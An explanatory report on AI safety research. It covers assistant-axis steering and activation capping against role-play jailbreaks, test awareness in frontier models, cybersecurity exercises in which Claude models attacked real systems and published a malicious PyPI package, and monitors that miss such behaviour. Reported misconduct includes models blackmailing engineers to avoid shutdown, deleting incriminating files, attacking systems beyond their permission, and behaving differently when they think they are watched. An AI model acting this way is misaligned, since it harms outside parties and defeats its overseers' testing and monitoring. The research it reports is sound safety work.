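Each persona vector tracks one trait. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that shows whether it is still acting as the helpful assistant its developers intended. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant or ghost, and again as itself. The axis is the model's average activation when answering as itself minus its average activation across the roles.

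Steering along the axis changed how the models presented themselves. When the researchers told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen. After they steered it away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

To find out when models drift without steering, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing. They moved away from it when users worked through emotional problems or pressed the models about their own nature.

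The user's latest message mattered most, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual slide. Its content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Practical questions could return a model to its normal range. In one conversation, a series of requests for explanations did this while Qwen was playing a broker of insider information. Qwen then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had answered the earlier unethical requests every time.

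Activation capping stops the model from moving too far in the wrong direction. At each chosen layer, it replaces the activation h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 2 and h is at 0.5, the formula moves h up to 2. If h is at 3, nothing changes. Lu and colleagues set τ close to the model's average position when it acts as itself, and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

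This cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed a conversation with a simulated user in distress, the capped Llama recognised warning signs that the original had missed.

The 60% figure may be optimistic because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the limit by comparing many settings on the same kinds of test. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time across the three models, so after a 60% cut, roughly a quarter to a third of attempts would still succeed. None of the ability tests involved writing in a character's voice, which capping might impair because such requests move a model along the axis. Lu and colleagues also did not test frontier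 models or models trained to reason.

### Moving behaviour and steadying it

The capping formula guarantees that, for any input, the activation at a capped layer will not fall below τ along the axis. It doesn't guarantee harmless behaviour, because the connection between the axis and harmful behaviour is only statistical. When Lu and colleagues had models play a role and then made a harmful request, the correlation between the model's position on the axis and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52. For example, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but models gave more harmful answers when playing the demon.

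Steering can also push individual inputs the wrong way. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that, for many behaviours, steering moved almost half the inputs opposite to the intended direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested vectors built from several kinds of prompt. Every kind worked on average, but between 29% and 43% of samples moved the wrong way. The average effect can be positive despite these failures because it also depends on how far each input moves. For example, if 65% of inputs move by 2 in the right direction and 35% move by 1 in the wrong one, the average is 0.95 in the right direction.

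Part of the cause is that models favour certain answers, such as A over B, even when the examples used to build the vector are balanced. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the effects in Tan and colleagues' results also shrank when the prompt contained extra instructions for or against the behaviour. It adds that the vectors carried over best when the model already behaved as intended, which is when steering is least needed.

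These experiments measured the model's preference between fixed answers, mostly in older models, so the failure rates may not apply to long replies. Developers can also screen out some unreliable vectors in advance, because *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors* found that steering is more dependable when the differences between paired activations all point in a similar direction. Even an uneven effect can be useful in pre-release audits, where testers steer a model to learn what affects it. It is a bigger problem in a safeguard, which has to work on the inputs that matter, because an attacker can look for inputs where it fails.

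Suppressing a bad trait may not produce the good behaviour wanted in its place. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a model pushed back in 16% of the cases where it should have, and steering it away from sycophancy raised this to only 20%. Steering with a direction built from examples of constructive pushback raised it to 39%, but also increased unwarranted pushback from 1% to 5%.

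Training is the usual alternative to steering, and it has a similar problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often affect it only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests whether it had trained on documents about well-behaved AI or misaligned AI.

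Training a model directly on test scenarios can make its misalignment harder to detect. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* discusses a test in which models blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. Training on similar scenarios reduced the blackmail but not the misalignment that separate audits found, so the test became less informative. Teaching models the reasons for good conduct generalised better.

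## Evidence from released and deployed systems

Developers test a model before release to predict how it will behave in use, but the prediction can fail if the model recognises the tests. Suppose a model never misbehaves in situations it identifies as tests, and misbehaves in 10% of all others. If it recognises 90% of the tests, its misbehaviour rate in testing will be 1%. If it mistakes only 10% of real situations for tests, its rate in use will be 9%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 9%.

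Models sometimes write that a situation looks like a test. Developers could exclude those responses from their results, but a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Asking the model directly is also unreliable because the question itself can suggest to the model that it is being tested, as *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of test awareness in models' activations.

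### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers usually publish a system card with a major model, describing its abilities, the tests they ran and the risks they found. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) includes an audit of the model's internals, which Anthropic believed was the first such audit of a frontier model before release.

The audit focused on test awareness because Sonnet 4.5 so often mentioned being tested. In scenarios from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), it did this unprompted 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Yet when AISI asked the models to tell tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as earlier models. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model could probably recognise tests early in training, and that later training made this recognition more prominent.

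The audit had four steps:

1. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared its features at an early and a late stage of training. On tests of misbehaviour, features for fake or fictional content were among those whose activity had grown the most.
2. The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent test awareness. Ten were autoencoder features. The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, one of which described a scenario as fictional and the other as real.
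3. They suppressed one direction at a time while the model responded to scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself.
4. They repeated the test with ten random features at the same strength.

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test | Misbehaviour, normal | Misbehaviour, awareness suppressed | Misbehaviour, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
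| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Steering with random features produced no misbehaviour on the 100 tempting scenarios, which suggests that the effect did not come from disturbing the model in general. The size of the effect is much less certain. Eight or nine failures in 100 prompts are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 16%. This was also the highest result from 14 directions, most of which gave 5% or less, and Anthropic had tuned the steering strength to make its effects as visible as possible without garbling the text.

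In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed an activation direction associated with being tested, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. The model may therefore have recognised the test without saying so. But it deleted the files without any of the deliberation that usually comes before such an act, so the steering may instead have impaired its reasoning.

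Loss of reasoning does not explain every case. When Anthropic suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content in a longer simulated task, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "Do Not Use" while writing that this broke the rules. In these longer tests, the model mostly misbehaved by complying with harmful instructions. Anthropic found no sign that it was trying to deceive its testers, and suggests that recognising a test may simply make its ethical principles more salient.

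If these features influence ordinary behaviour, their natural activity should help predict it. Anthropic checked this on 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features separated good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance, so they explain little of the variation between responses.

Anthropic concluded that test awareness accounts for only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. Even with this awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than Sonnet 4 did without suppression, and Sonnet 4 may itself have behaved better because it recognised some tests.

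According to the news site gentic.news, AISI later repeated the steering procedure from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card on a blackmail scenario. Control directions unrelated to tests changed behaviour as much as directions designed to represent test awareness. Random features had no such effect in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, but it tested only ten. A change in behaviour after steering is therefore weak evidence about test awareness unless many control directions do not change the behaviour.

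### Test awareness in later system cards

Test awareness has since affected which results developers publish. Anthropic left the full results of one test suite out of the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. The suite consisted of variations on three extreme scenarios, and the model's output often identified them as tests. Anthropic expected that the model also recognised the rest as tests without saying so. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the passage that explains this decision.

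System cards now regularly include evidence from activations. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of audit transcripts. It also reports that representations of rule-breaking and concealment were often active while the model was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of this. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had "so far shown only modest behavioral effects".

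OpenAI's models show the same tendency. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, found test awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and added six days later that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the findings on test awareness.

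In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores are bad news because tests become more misleading as models improve. This is plausible, but the scores alone cannot confirm it. If awareness improves a model's behaviour in tests, the newer model may behave worse outside them than its scores suggest. If awareness has little effect, as Anthropic reported for Sonnet 5, the two models may be similarly aligned.

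These percentages do not form a trend. The share of Sonnet 4.5's responses that mentioned a test ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the test set. Apollo's figure for that model was 58%, but this does not show that GPT-6 Astra is less aware of being tested, because the tests may have differed. Only comparisons on the same tests, such as AISI's comparison of three Claude models, show that awareness rose from one model to another.

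### When the simulation was real

Recognising a test seemed to improve Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, but in four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, believing they were in a test seems to have made Claude models behave worse. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet, and they attacked real systems.

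In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a package containing harmful code on PyPI, a public site that Python programmers use to share and download software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model described its surroundings as a simulated internet. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion for only about 1% of its actions.

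Anthropic's first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed the attacks to the models' sincere belief that the targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September because the only evidence for it was the models' statements about their beliefs.

To find out what would have stopped the models, the researchers edited the transcripts and reran the models from chosen points:

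| Model | Edit | Result in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% acted outside the test environment |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was on the public internet | None uploaded the package by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% accessed or attacked a real company's site |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
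| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site prohibiting access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A message to the model prohibiting access | 0% |

When there were signs that the target was real, the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model's actions stayed the same. A check on its stated beliefs would therefore have given false reassurance. Opus 4.7 already treated its target as real but assumed that it had permission, so only evidence about permission made a difference. The two models came from the same developer and did similar harm for different reasons, so a fix for one might not have worked on the other.

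Even clear instructions became less effective within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it of the limits of its task just before a harmful action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Tests with short conversations would miss this instability, and the runs in these incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours.

The incidents also make test awareness harder to interpret, because a model's belief that a situation is artificial can make test results look either better or worse than its behaviour in use. A developer therefore cannot correct for this belief with a single adjustment. Sonnet 4.5's scenarios looked like tests of ethics, while a hacking exercise looks like a game in which nobody gets hurt. Anthropic later built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31%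 for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake, although in the simulation this belief was correct.

### What the activations showed

Anthropic used two tools to examine activations for signs that the models doubted their own statements. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) briefly describes in plain English what an activation represents, though its descriptions can include made-up details. The template lens (T-lens) measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word.

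Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of them (19%), the NLA descriptions indicated that it was real, although nothing in the surrounding text raised that possibility. At one point, the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, while the NLA described a real one. In the T-lens, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were slightly elevated at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

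These results are consistent with an unspoken doubt, but they could have other causes. A description of a real payment page may reflect how the page looked rather than what the model concluded about it. Anthropic also does not report how often the NLA calls a simulated environment real, which would show how many of the 44 cases to expect from error alone.

The second model, an internal research model, attacked an unrelated company after its own target had shut down. When asked whether it would continue if it knew the target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 responses, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task anyway. The NLA consistently described 10 of the 210 as rationalisation. Anthropic found no reliable signal of this kind in responses where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If that comparison used only the remaining 15 responses, it is not very informative,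 because at a rate of 10 in 210, a sample of 15 would contain no cases about half the time.

Anthropic calls this evidence only weakly suggestive. It placed more trust in the models' written reasoning and their answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting those. The clearest evidence about stability came from the edited transcripts, which researchers can study without looking inside the model.

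### Monitors in use

Activations can also serve as a safeguard while a model is running. Reading them with a probe adds little computation, because the model has to produce them anyway. Anthropic's released models have classifiers that block help with hacking, but the company had switched these off for the exercises, as is standard. It later ran them, along with other monitors, on the three incidents it studied in depth.

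| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking classifiers (probe scores on actions) | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns |
| Auto mode, which checks each action before it runs | 66% of actions | 7% of actions | 55% of actions |
| Language model that reads transcripts afterwards | About 1% of actions | Caught the incident | About 50% of actions |

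The hacking classifiers end a session after one flagged turn, so they would have stopped all three incidents. However, they also flagged many turns before the models reached the real internet, when the models were doing the exercise as intended. The classifiers detect hacking regardless of its target, and Anthropic does not use them in such exercises because they flag too much.

Anthropic's assessment omits the classifiers' false-alarm rate and cost, so it describes their performance only partly. False alarms matter a great deal in long sessions. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless turn in a thousand, and its errors were independent, it would end about 63% of harmless 1,000-turn sessions. Results on known incidents also may not carry over to new kinds of input, a weakness that Huang and colleagues found in ordinary probes.

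The monitor that read transcripts afterwards failed on Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the messages and actions, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50% of actions. The monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model had not noticed the harm and written about it.

### Incident records and release decisions

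Observing real systems can prove that a failure is possible, but it rarely puts an upper bound on how often the failure will happen. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other logs. Claude reviewed 9.2 million of them, and the search found no further incidents as severe.

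The second search is reassuring, but it does not support a statistical bound as random trials would. The transcripts were not a random sample of how people use the models, and nobody knows what share of serious cases the search would miss. The detailed findings also come from only three transcripts, all from exercises built by one outside company.

What the public learns depends largely on developers, who choose which tests to run and which results to publish. In this case, Anthropic investigated its own models and relied heavily on language models to classify the responses. It has since given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation of at least eight weeks.

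The release of Mythos 5 shows how such evidence can mislead developers. Anthropic had trained two versions, one with early exercises that rewarded the model for giving up when a legitimate obstacle made a task impossible, and one without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

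Neither version had been tested on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. After the incidents, Anthropic built a test of biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained on more of the alignment exercises averaged about 2.8. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely when it chose which version to release.
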